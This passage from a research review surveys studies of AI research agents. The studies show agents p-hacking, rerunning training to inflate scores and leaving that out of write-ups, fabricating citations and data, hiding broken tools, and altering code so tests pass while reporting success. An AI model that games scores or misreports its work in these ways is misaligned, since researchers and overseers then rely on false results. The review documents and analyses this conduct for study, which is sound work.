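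They also argue that Claude Code reached this result by leaving out decision rules rather than weakening them. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans contained an explicit rule, and none of those 11 runs found support. When the prompt asked for selection, eight plans contained a rule and two conclusions quoted one, down from 11 and ten. At least ten of the 12 runs without a rule found support.

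However, their counts also show that the lack of a rule can't be the whole explanation. Eighteen runs found support and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule found support too. Alizadeh and colleagues identify three runs in which the agent softened its standard. In one, it chose a rule after seeing that 16 of 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction, and in another it didn't rely on the test its own plan had named as the main one. A written rule seems to help when nobody is pressing for an answer, but it is a much weaker safeguard when the person giving the instructions wants a particular result, unless somebody checks that the agent followed the rule.

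Claude Code did what its user asked in these 20 runs, so they are poor evidence that it would p-hack on its own. They do show that a user can get a favourable verdict without asking for a false number. Asher and colleagues found a similar weakness in both agents, but Codex largely resisted here, so the wording, the model and the task all seem to matter.

### "Purely to fish for better checkpoints"

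*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which the research organisation Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new post-training technique, a way of improving a language model after its initial training. Nobody asked the agents to report results selectively. For comparison, the team used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two agents in the main test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

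Neither agent's method came close to SDPO. When they struggled to make progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Each extra run adds checkpoints (saved copies of the model) to choose from, so the best score rises as the arithmetic predicts. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although its reported score suggested that it did. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO. It also slowed training, and the figure was 15% when the researchers compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task.

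Both agents recognised in their transcripts that the extra runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the metrics, and Sol's write-up did not mention them.

This is much stronger evidence of deception than a mismatch between a paper and its code. Owen and Bye call the behaviour likely reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. They consider it unclear how far the agents were cheating intentionally, confused or incoherent. Whatever its motive, Sol had recognised that the reruns would inflate its score, and it left them out of a report whose readers needed to know about them. Fable 5's case is less clear-cut because it partly disclosed what it had done, but a reader would still have got the wrong idea of what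 the technique could do.

The write-ups had other faults that careful wording made hard to spot. Both described at length mechanisms that did little, and both barely acknowledged earlier work, though the agents' reasoning showed that they had relied on it. Owen and Bye judged that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score with a method it derived from a partial version of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account, although it had searched the starting code for that name.

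InnovationEval has so far tested only a handful of models on one research problem, so it can't show how often agents p-hack. But it does show that current models can p-hack without the user asking them to, and that a person may have to read the transcripts to detect it.

### Agents that gave up their best claims

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), another case study, found nearly the opposite. In it, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was whether adjusting a language model's internal numbers can control its personality traits. The other was how to detect when a program that makes predictions from tables of data is becoming less accurate. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded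 the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

Reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personality traits, found the methods bizarre and wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". Before the experiment, 11 collaborators had answered a question about whether the agent would p-hack or cherry-pick, and seven expected it to.

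Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and all their committed code, and found no case of an agent hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents began with ambitious claims and dropped them as the evidence came in. In the personality project, the agent tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's headline claim. It later spent nine hours of computing on a new method and recorded that it failed. In the other project, a repeat of the experiment on a second model seemed to turn the agent's negative finding into a positive one, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

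The reviewer's remark and the log review are compatible. Africa could see that the agent had chosen its five main traits by hand and gave little justification for its data, and such choices can shape a result even when the researcher hides nothing. P-hacking also requires concealment, and the logs showed none. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught every case before the final draft.

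The agents tended to make the opposite mistake, giving up promising ideas after small, weak tests. One then argued from a few failures that no solution of that type could exist, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". A small experiment can easily miss a real effect. If six independent tests each have a 30% chance of detecting the effect, all six will miss it about 12% of the time (0.7⁶). Some of the collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking, because it gave the agent a paper it could finish. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed, since they reserve the term for a paper that earns a high score for an attractive but unsupported result.

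These findings come from only five runs on two research questions, including two pilot runs and a repeat of one project with another model, and a log reviewer can miss things. The result on honesty is a little more credible because some of the team's core members are publicly sceptical of claims that AI will soon automate AI research, so they had no obvious reason to overlook misconduct by the agents.

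The repeat used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that inflated their scores in InnovationEval. This time it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. The difference may come from the goal. InnovationEval gave the agent a score to beat, and rerunning the same training was an easy way to get a higher one. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper that would satisfy expert reviewers, and a well-supported negative result was an acceptable outcome. The two studies also differ in subject, software and instructions, and Sol attempted only one of the two projects, so the comparison is suggestive at best. A better test would give the same agent the same problem twice, once with a score to beat and once with equal credit for an honestly reported failure.

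## Nonexistent citations from deep-research tools

In InnovationEval, both agents barely acknowledged earlier work they had relied on. A reference list can also include an article that doesn't exist, or a real one that doesn't contain the claim it is cited for. These errors matter most in reports from deep-research tools, because these reports consist almost entirely of other people's findings and can cite more than a hundred web pages.

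### From a search query to a reference list

Many deep-research tools divide the work among several agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, using three leading open-source tools: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. An orchestrator receives the user's question and hands parts of it to researcher agents. Each researcher sends queries to a search component, which returns web addresses, excerpts and short summaries. The researcher turns these into notes with sources, and the orchestrator merges the notes into a report with a reference list.

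A finding, its authors and its web address have to stay correctly matched through several rounds of rewriting. Unless the developers' software handles addresses separately, a language model writes the citation out again each time, just as it writes any other text.

Research agents sometimes cite references that their searches never returned. Language models are trained on huge numbers of reference lists, so they can produce authors, a title and a DOI that suit a topic without looking anything up. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the team's own work on agents for the Earth sciences. In one literature-review session, 7 of the 21 DOIs the agent cited had not appeared in any of its search results. Some of the seven contained formatting errors typical of text recalled from training. The team calls the references fabricated, but its test would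 also flag a real DOI that the agent recalled correctly, so seven may overstate the number of nonexistent works. Even then, the agent would be citing an article it hadn't looked up. The team collected such incidents to illustrate failures and warns against inferring rates from them.

The model can also get the address wrong. A website's addresses follow a pattern, and a model that has seen many of them can write a new one in the right form. In *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found an example in a report by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they had connected to a search engine. To support a claim about counting bus passengers with cameras, the model gave an address on the research-sharing site ResearchGate. The address had the site's usual form, a long number followed by a title, but it led to no page.

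Agents can cite files that don't exist even when they work directly from the source. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*, had a coding agent describe 141 software repositories and cite the exact files behind its descriptions. Of its 3,547 references, 102 named a path that did not exist in the cited version. Of these, 27 referred to something the reference format couldn't express, such as a commit message. The other 75 (2.1% of all references) were wrong.

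### A real paper with the wrong author

Li and colleagues also found a case in which OpenAI Deep Research cited a real source but got the name wrong. Writing about text-to-SQL, the task of turning an ordinary question into a database query, it credited "Kulkarni et al. (2025) and others" with a training method that gives a model a reward of 1 if its query returns the correct answer and 0 if not. It cited section 3.2 of a paper as its source.

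The paper exists, and that section does describe a reward scheme for text-to-SQL, but the paper has no author named Kulkarni. Someone with that name had published another paper on the same subject, but the report did not cite it. Li and colleagues suspect that the model took the name from that paper, which was in its training data, and attached it to the one it had found.

This citation is unsupported because the source does not show that Kulkarni introduced the method. A reader who opened the paper and found the reward scheme could still miss the mistake if they didn't check the author list.

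### Sources lost between agents

Merging notes can introduce further errors. In one example from Hirsch and colleagues, a researcher's note linked a point about Berkshire Hathaway's investments to the company's 1992 shareholder letter. The orchestrator paraphrased the point and dropped the link. In another, a note cited a World Bank document for figures on central banks' investments, and the orchestrator used the figures but cited a different World Bank document.

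A citation may also support only part of a sentence. A researcher agent wrote that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a press release. The press release supports the $1 billion figure, but the percentage came from other documents that the agent had read and not cited.

MS-Agent sometimes leaves the codes its agents use for their notes, such as "Note: 02e74b", in the finished report, where they are useless to a reader. *PseudoBench* (2026), a test of papers written by research agents, separately counts references to an agent's own prompt, code or output files. Unlike invented publications, these materials exist, but a reader can't look them up in a library.

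### Why access to search only partly helps

A model without search has to cite from memory and often fabricates references. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) cite a 2023 study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, and a later study of 13 models in which the rates ranged from 14% to 95%. When Rao and colleagues tested systems with search, they found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited had probably never existed. The comparison is rough because the older studies tested different models and mostly counted scholarly references, but the gap suggests that search helps a great deal.

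Search helps because the results give the model real addresses to copy. The model can still rely on memory if the search finds nothing useful, a page won't load, or an early result is no longer in its working text. A search failure can also go unnoticed. In one of Kuznetsov and colleagues' systems, a software change broke the literature search, and the system recorded each crash as "no relevant documents found". It kept answering questions without using any literature. The team discovered the fault only when it later found 28 identical errors in the logs.

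Rao and colleagues suggest letting a tool print only the addresses of pages it has visited. Ordinary software could enforce this by inserting the address after the model picks a source by number. That should eliminate nearly all nonexistent addresses, but the model could still pick the wrong number, so unsupported citations would remain.

### How many addresses never existed

To measure the problem, Rao and colleagues used stored answers to 100 research queries in Chinese and English. They examined two deep-research tools and eight models with ordinary web search, and extracted 23,269 web addresses. (The paper's abstract gives 53,090, which does not match its own count by system.)

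A program tried to open each address and treated it as dead if it got an error code or no connection. The exception was code 403, which websites often send to block automated visitors. The program then looked for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old copies of web pages. A copy from any date meant that the page had once existed. If the archive had no copy, Rao and colleagues classified the address as hallucinated.

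| System | Addresses | Probably never existed | Existed once, now dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
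| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |

The last column gives a clue to where the addresses came from. Real pages often disappear, so a tool that copies addresses from a search index will sometimes copy a dead one. But the archive had no copy of any of the roughly 109 dead addresses that the four GPT models together produced. Rao and colleagues think this fits a model that writes addresses without using its search results, although they could not inspect the systems to confirm it.

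The paper's claim that its rates are lower bounds is doubtful because the archive is incomplete. A real page that went offline before the archive saved it will count as one that never existed, which raises the rates. Other errors lower them, for example when the archive has stored an error page under an invented address. The ranking of the systems is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

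The two deep-research tools had a combined rate of invented addresses of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the other eight systems. Rao and colleagues suggest that errors may build up over many steps of searching and summarizing. However, Gemini's tool supplied nearly three quarters of the deep-research addresses, so the combined rate mostly reflects its results. OpenAI's tool had a lower rate than all four of the company's models with ordinary search, so a longer research process doesn't necessarily produce more invented addresses.

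The number of nonexistent addresses in a report also depends on how many the tool cites. Gemini's tool gave about 113 addresses per query, so its 13.3% rate means roughly 15 nonexistent ones in each report. OpenAI's gave about 41, of which between one and two were nonexistent. Newer versions have replaced all ten systems, and their rates may be quite different.

A second test used questions from 32 academic and professional fields and three somewhat newer models, and covered 168,021 addresses. For this test, Rao and colleagues report only the share of dead addresses, without separating those that never existed. That share was 8.2% overall and ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

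### What a link checker fixed

Rao and colleagues also wrote urlhealth, an 83-line program that automates the same test, and gave it to three models as a tool. The models answered 435 questions and could check and replace their citations before finishing. The share of addresses that urlhealth confirmed as dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

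The true shares are probably somewhat higher. Urlhealth could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, usually because of a paywall, a timeout or a block on automated visitors. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that rate holds for all of them, the total would be about 3% for GPT-5.1 and Claude and 1% for Gemini. The paper also lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as likely hallucinated, which is hard to reconcile with 0.6% unless the higher figure includes addresses that the model proposed and later dropped.

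A model also has to act on the result of a check. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 48 hallucinated addresses remained.

Even a perfect link checker establishes only that a page exists. A model can pass the check by replacing a dead link with any live page on the same topic, but that page may not support the claim it is cited for. The experiment did not measure how often this happened.

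### Real sources that do not support the claim

Studies of unsupported citations compare the text of a report with the pages it cites. Li and colleagues gave deep-research tools 100 assignments derived from published survey papers, and used an LLM judge to look for the passage supporting each cited statement. In July 2025, 21% of the cited statements from OpenAI Deep Research and 27% of those from Gemini Deep Research did not match their sources. With roughly 90 cited statements per report, that is about 19 mismatches in each OpenAI report and 26 in each Gemini report. These figures include some nonexistent citations, because a statement with an invented link has no source to match.

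OpenAI Deep Research ran on the o3 model. When Li and colleagues gave o3 a basic search tool that it could call at most five times, 69% of its cited statements did not match their sources. The large difference between this setup and Deep Research suggests that how a research tool gathers and tracks its sources matters as much as whether it can search.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, separated claims with the wrong source from claims with no source at all. They split the output of six tools into individual claims and compared each with the pages the tool had cited. If those pages did not support the claim, they searched everything else the tool had retrieved. Depending on the tool, 7% to 21% of claims were supported by a page it had retrieved but not cited. For another 10% to 15%, they found no support anywhere in the recorded search history.

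These rates come from unusually difficult tasks. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the 100 tasks because they had caused the most errors in two other tools, and altered the other 25 so that they had no correct answer. The tools rarely built a new step on an earlier false claim, doing so in at most 1.8% of steps in the five tools where the researchers could measure it.

### Tracing errors to particular agents

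Hirsch and colleagues used the logs of their three open-source tools to trace each error to the agent that introduced it. They removed any address that the tool had never retrieved, so the study is mainly about missing and unsupported citations. Of the sentences that needed a citation, 59% had adequate support in AI-Q's reports, 29% in MS-Agent's and 7% in TrajectoryKit's.

The tracing method compares each agent's output with what that agent received. An agent that faithfully repeats a false note has made no new mistake, so the tracing continues back to the agent that wrote it. In one case, a search tool's summary contained an invented claim about the US Space Force, which the researcher agent and then the orchestrator passed on unchanged.

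| Part of AI-Q | Share of its sampled output with a mistake | Share of errors in final reports traced to it |
|---|---|---|
| Search summaries covering several documents | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its notes did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a source or relying on a note that never had one.

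The orchestrator made far fewer mistakes than the researcher but was responsible for most of the errors. One reason is that many faulty notes never reach the report. Another is that the tracing starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator copies it but drops the link, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator because of the missing link and stops before reaching the invented figure. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors to which the orchestrator contributed, and fixing the orchestrator alone would not make all of those sentences true.

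When the search components handled one document at a time, only 3.8% of AI-Q's excerpts and 0.9% of MS-Agent's summaries had a problem. This fits the idea that agents lose track of sources when they combine several documents, though the components also ran on different models. TrajectoryKit used a small model throughout, and its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

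Two small changes to AI-Q seemed to help. Giving the orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the researchers' notes raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of 50 tasks. Telling it not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. The standard errors are three to four points, so either gain could be partly luck. The figures also depend on an LLM judge, which agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

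### Nonexistent references in published papers

Nonexistent references now also appear in published papers, but these papers have human authors, and the counts don't show that a research agent wrote any of them. In most cases, a person probably asked a chatbot for references or for help with a draft and did not check the result. The audits cover only the finished papers, so they can't identify the tool, and some of the errors may be entirely human.

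*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) is the largest audit, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online collections. It conservatively estimates that 146,932 nonexistent references appeared in 2025 alone. They were more common in papers whose language showed signs of AI-assisted writing, which supports the explanation that chatbots invented them, and in papers by small and early-career teams. Yin also found that journals and preprint moderators catch only a fraction of them.

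Papers with such references are still a small minority. The biomedical audit that Retraction Watch reported found them in one of every 277 papers in 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found them in about 300, or 1.7%, of 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Its researchers searched for each cited title in a database of papers, then checked the unmatched ones by hand. According to Rao and colleagues, the audit found more than ten times as many nonexistent references in 2025 as in 2024.

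The manual check is essential. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated, in 14 papers. It required clear evidence that a reference was invented, so it may have missed some. At SIGCSE TS, one of the field's main conferences, the number of confirmed hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Those 17 were in only seven publications, so a few careless teams can change the count considerably.

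Peer reviewers at leading AI conferences also missed nonexistent citations. In a statistics blog post, *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica (2026) cites an analysis that found them in at least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. GPTZero, a company that sells citation checks, publicized findings from the same conference. According to The Decoder, the false references often combine or paraphrase real titles and authors, or expand an author's initials into the wrong name. GPTZero had also found more than 50 hallucinated citations in papers under review for ICLR 2026. The company profits from concern about the problem, but anyone can check its examples by searching for the titles.

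### Penalties for authors

Conferences have started to reject papers over a nonexistent reference even after accepting them. ACL (2026), a leading conference on language technology, rejected more than 100 accepted papers during its final checks. An automated system flagged suspicious citations, and senior organizers confirmed that the works did not exist. The organizers rejected the papers whether a person or a language model had made up the reference. They later decided that the rejected papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

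NeurIPS and ICLR also treat hallucinated citations as grounds for rejection or retraction, according to The Decoder. The guidelines for papers on datasets and evaluations from NeurIPS (2026) make authors responsible for verifying citations in any text that AI helped write. The main-track handbook from NeurIPS (2026) allows the conference to revoke a paper's publication status for breaches of its ethics code. GPTZero's Edward Tian told Fortune (2026) that ICLR has hired the company to check future submissions.

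The strictest penalty is from arXiv, where many scientists post papers before peer review. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, gave as examples hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. If a submission contains such evidence, he wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper," according to 404 Media. After the ban, another venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will post them, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described the same high threshold for suspension to CERN Courier (2026).

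Jessica describes a debate among computer scientists over whether conferences should retract papers with a nonexistent reference or let the authors correct them. A correction makes sense if the reference was incidental and the experiments are sound. The argument for rejection is that the reference shows how carefully the authors checked everything else, which reviewers usually can't see. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research-integrity experts support arXiv's ban but warn that it may be impossible to enforce at scale.

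These penalties depend on evidence that a careless author can easily remove. Someone who runs a link checker before submitting will avoid a ban without having read any of the sources. Unsupported citations will remain, and it is much harder to prove that they are unsupported, because a reviewer has to open each source and decide whether it supports the paper's claim.

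## Why agents fabricate: missing inputs, pressure to finish and rewards for looking successful

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why agents produce made-up references and other false content. Agents may be unable to do the work, or may lose track of what they have done. Their instructions may require a finished product whatever happens. Their training may have rewarded reports that only looked successful. They may also be imitating a scientific literature that consists mostly of successes.

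Several of these explanations could apply to the same agent, but they have different remedies. More capable models would make fewer mistakes, and better instructions would reduce the pressure to finish, but fabrication that training has rewarded could persist despite both.

### Limited ability and lost context

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a paper with little human help. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned experiments and evaluated the output, while Claude Code did the programming and most of the writing. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper, accepted by the Agents4Science conference, on detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules). The team found six recurring problems.

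| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Defaults from training data | Installing an old version of a software library despite an instruction to search for the newest |
| Implementation drift | Replacing a complicated method with a simpler one when training ran slowly |
| Lost memory and context | Making up new settings instead of using the ones in the plan |
| Overexcitement | Calling a paper the first ever in its field, whatever the results |
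| Weak knowledge of the field | Testing a new method although the baseline scored 95% below its published level |
| Poor scientific judgement | Running an experiment with only one random seed |

Implementation drift, in which an agent departs from the planned method while writing the code, can easily lead to fabrication. In one project, an agent had to combine a learned model of an environment with a method that searches ahead through possible actions. Training hit a time limit after 1% of the planned steps. The agent treated the slow run as an error and rewrote the program around a much simpler method, which it described as "vastly more efficient". The project failed before the writing stage, but a paper that still described the original method would have been a fabrication, even though the change began as an attempt to fix a slow program.

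Trehan and Chopra also traced some false claims of success to the way agents shared information. The evaluating agent relied on summaries from the experiment stage rather than the raw logs, so an overoptimistic summary could reach the paper without any later agent seeing the evidence against it. The team studied only four projects and made no controlled comparisons, so they couldn't measure how common these problems are.

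*PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents reproduce physics papers, found a similar pattern that did end in fabrication. An agent would write plausible simulation code, run into errors or slow performance, and then fill the output files using simplified formulas, typed-in values or hand-fitted curves. The instructions prohibited typed-in outputs, and the researchers suspect that this rule lost its influence over a long run, which would make lost context part of the cause. But an agent that still had the rule in context and broke it would produce the same files. One way to distinguish the two explanations would be to repeat the rule just before the agent writes its output.

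In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs. Neither difficulty nor a shortage of context explains the results, because all the files worked and each collection fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. In their prompts, the researchers asked agents to explain the scope of their review and put no pressure on them to hide anything.

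The agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), even though a file counted as opened if the agent read a single distinctive line. In 53% of those incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 28% it didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 of 59. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

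An agent can lose track of its work even when its context window is large enough to hold it. But an agent that had only lost count could check, or say it was unsure. Lost context better explains the misattributed numbers in *Beyond fabrication*, since an agent can copy a baseline's score into the wrong row without any motive.

### Imitation of published research

Published papers mostly describe experiments that worked. Trehan and Chopra note the lack of recorded failures and quote the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who observed the same in mathematics. A model trained to predict the next word in such papers will learn that a results section usually follows a methods section and that the new method usually outperforms the alternatives. It will see far fewer papers reporting that an experiment could not be completed, for example because a dataset would not download.

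This could explain the positive spin in some AI-written papers, such as the "3.3% improvement" that The AI Scientist reported for a worse score. The evidence is indirect, though, because none of these studies compared models trained on different literatures. Imitation also doesn't always lead to positive spin. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents replaced their early, more marketable claims with negative results. Trehan and Chopra themselves suspect that the cause is the later stage of training, in which human raters reward answers that seem agreeable and helpful.

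### Empty datasets and instructions not to stop

*SciIntegrity-Bench* tests what agents do when they can't honestly complete a task. It has 33 tasks, three for each of 11 kinds of misconduct, and treats admitting failure as the only right answer. In one task, the agent has to analyse readings from industrial machines, but the data file contains nine column headings and no readings. The agent can call a "done" function when it has written a report or a "quit" function if the task is impossible.

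The researchers ran seven models on every task and graded the 231 runs by hand. They report an "integrity problem rate" of 34.2%, or 79 runs. They classed 43 of these as flawed, meaning the work was unsound or incomplete but did not involve misconduct. The other 36, or 15.6% of all runs, involved explicit misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one such run out of 33 and Kimi 2.5 Pro had 12.

The rate of misconduct varied widely by type of task. Agents committed misconduct in a third of the runs with missing data and a third of those in which they could not follow a required procedure. No agent peeked at test data or reported only the favourable metrics. The researchers suggest that models have learned familiar rules of data science better than they have learned when to stop.

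In the task with the empty machine file, Claude reported loading 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C and drew up a maintenance schedule for four machines that were not in the data. In another task, Qwen had to use a particular Anthropic model but had no access key. It wrote a fake reply from Anthropic's service, with a message number and usage statistics, and based its analysis on it.

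The agent's standard instructions probably contributed to these results. They prohibited "stopping or giving up due to errors, missing data, or uncertainty". They allowed the "quit" function for unsolvable tasks, but described using it as project failure. The 34.2% therefore comes from agents whose instructions largely ruled out the answer that the benchmark treats as correct. The agents were not instructed to hide what they had done, so concealment is harder to excuse than the decision to continue.

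To measure the effect of this pressure, the researchers repeated the three missing-data tasks with and without those instructions. Each model attempted each task three times under both conditions.

| Outcome | With pressure to finish | Without those instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent made synthetic data | 36 of 63 runs (57.1%) | 35 of 63 runs (55.6%) |
| Agent made synthetic data and did not disclose it | 13 of 63 runs (20.6%) | 2 of 63 runs (3.2%) |

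Removing explicit pressure hardly changed how often agents made up data, but it made them much more likely to disclose it. Among runs with synthetic data, the share that hid it fell from 36% to 6%. The researchers conclude that models tend to complete tasks even without explicit pressure. This is plausible, but the task still asked for a report, so some pressure remained. The 63 runs also come from only 21 combinations of model and task, and the researchers counted three partial disclosures as disclosures.

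According to the paper's abstract, all seven models made synthetic data when data were missing, but the detailed results for the repeated runs contradict this. GPT-5.2 never made synthetic data in either condition. Under pressure, the other six made it in every run of two tasks but never in the third, which included a week of real electricity-use data that they could analyse. The agents could therefore work honestly with incomplete data when they had enough for a limited report.

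Disclosure is also a limited measure of honesty. The researchers found that in some reports, the agent added a warning to the limitations section but left the main findings, tables and recommendations unchanged. Someone who read only the maintenance schedule would miss the warning and send a technician to a machine that might not exist.

### Broken tools and missing files

Employees sometimes hide problems from their managers to protect their reputations. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for similar behaviour in agents and called it "agentic upward deception". An agent meets their definition if its final report suggests more success than its actions achieved, whether or not it intended to mislead.

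The study used 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, with 40 tasks of each of five types. Each task was designed so that something would go wrong. GPT-5 judged the responses of 11 models, including its own. An agent counted as honest if it gave any hint that it had used a substitute.

| What went wrong | What the agent did without disclosing it | Average rate | Range across models |
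|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | Gave an answer anyway | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | Gave an answer anyway | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| The requested file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | Used the similar file | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
| There was no download tool | Left out the failed download | 72.0% | 30.0–97.5% |
| There was no download tool | Made up the file | 22.3% | 5.0–42.5% |
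| The file did not exist online | Left out the missing file | 58.4% | 0–82.5% |
| The file did not exist online | Made up the file | 44.5% | 0–70.0% |

(The paper gives averages of 60.7% and 45.0% for the last two rows, which don't match its own figures for the individual models.)

Many of the reading tasks had required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. Guo and colleagues then removed this requirement for three of the models with high rates. Unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2, and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Part of the original rate may therefore come from agents following the required format, because an agent that may reply only with an option cannot report a broken tool.

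Telling agents not to guess or simulate, and to report problems promptly, also helped. The rates fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for DeepSeek, from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi and from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM. These are relative reductions of between 40% and 61%, though Guo and colleagues call them limited. The remaining failures are far too common for medical or financial work.

Other changes did little. When the researchers removed the follow-up task and asked only for a download, agents mentioned the failure somewhat more often, but they made up files at least as often as before. Removing hints about the file's contents had no clear effect.

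GPT-5 was an exception in that it always disclosed the problem when the file did not exist online. It often wrote a stand-in file, but labelled the contents as synthetic. Guo and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's specific measures against deception. Yet GPT-5 answered without disclosing the problem in 62.5% of the tasks where the reading tool was broken. Training may have taught it to be honest in some situations without the behaviour carrying over to others.

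Guo and colleagues suspect that training emphasizes looking helpful and complete more than having a verified source. They also note that a failed tool usually produces only a short line of text, with no penalty for ignoring it, so the agent can carry on as if the tool had worked. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, but Smyth and colleagues found misleading reports from much newer models without breaking any tools.

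### Rewards for looking successful

A reward reflects only what the grader sees, so training can reinforce a convincing imitation of honest work, especially if the imitation takes less effort. This is an old argument in AI safety, and in April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that it describes current models.

Greenblatt had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long, difficult projects that ran without supervision. The models would leave out the harder parts of a task, report that they had finished, and present the result in a way that made the omissions easy to miss. In one case, Greenblatt asked for a program to switch to a different way of running several operations at once. The model wrote new versions of most functions, but the program and its existing tests kept using the old ones, so the tests passed. In its summary,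 the model called this an "additive approach".

Greenblatt calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects it comes from poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. On this account, the model may have picked up many separate habits that each earned good scores, such as skipping a step that might visibly fail. It wouldn't need a single plan or goal. Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, but thought their reports on very hard tasks were often extremely misleading.

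These are one experienced user's observations, and Greenblatt acknowledges that such unusual projects probably make the problem more likely. It was often hard to tell whether a model lacked the skill to notice a flaw or tended not to mention it. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected similar behaviour to persist on tasks that even experts find hard to judge.

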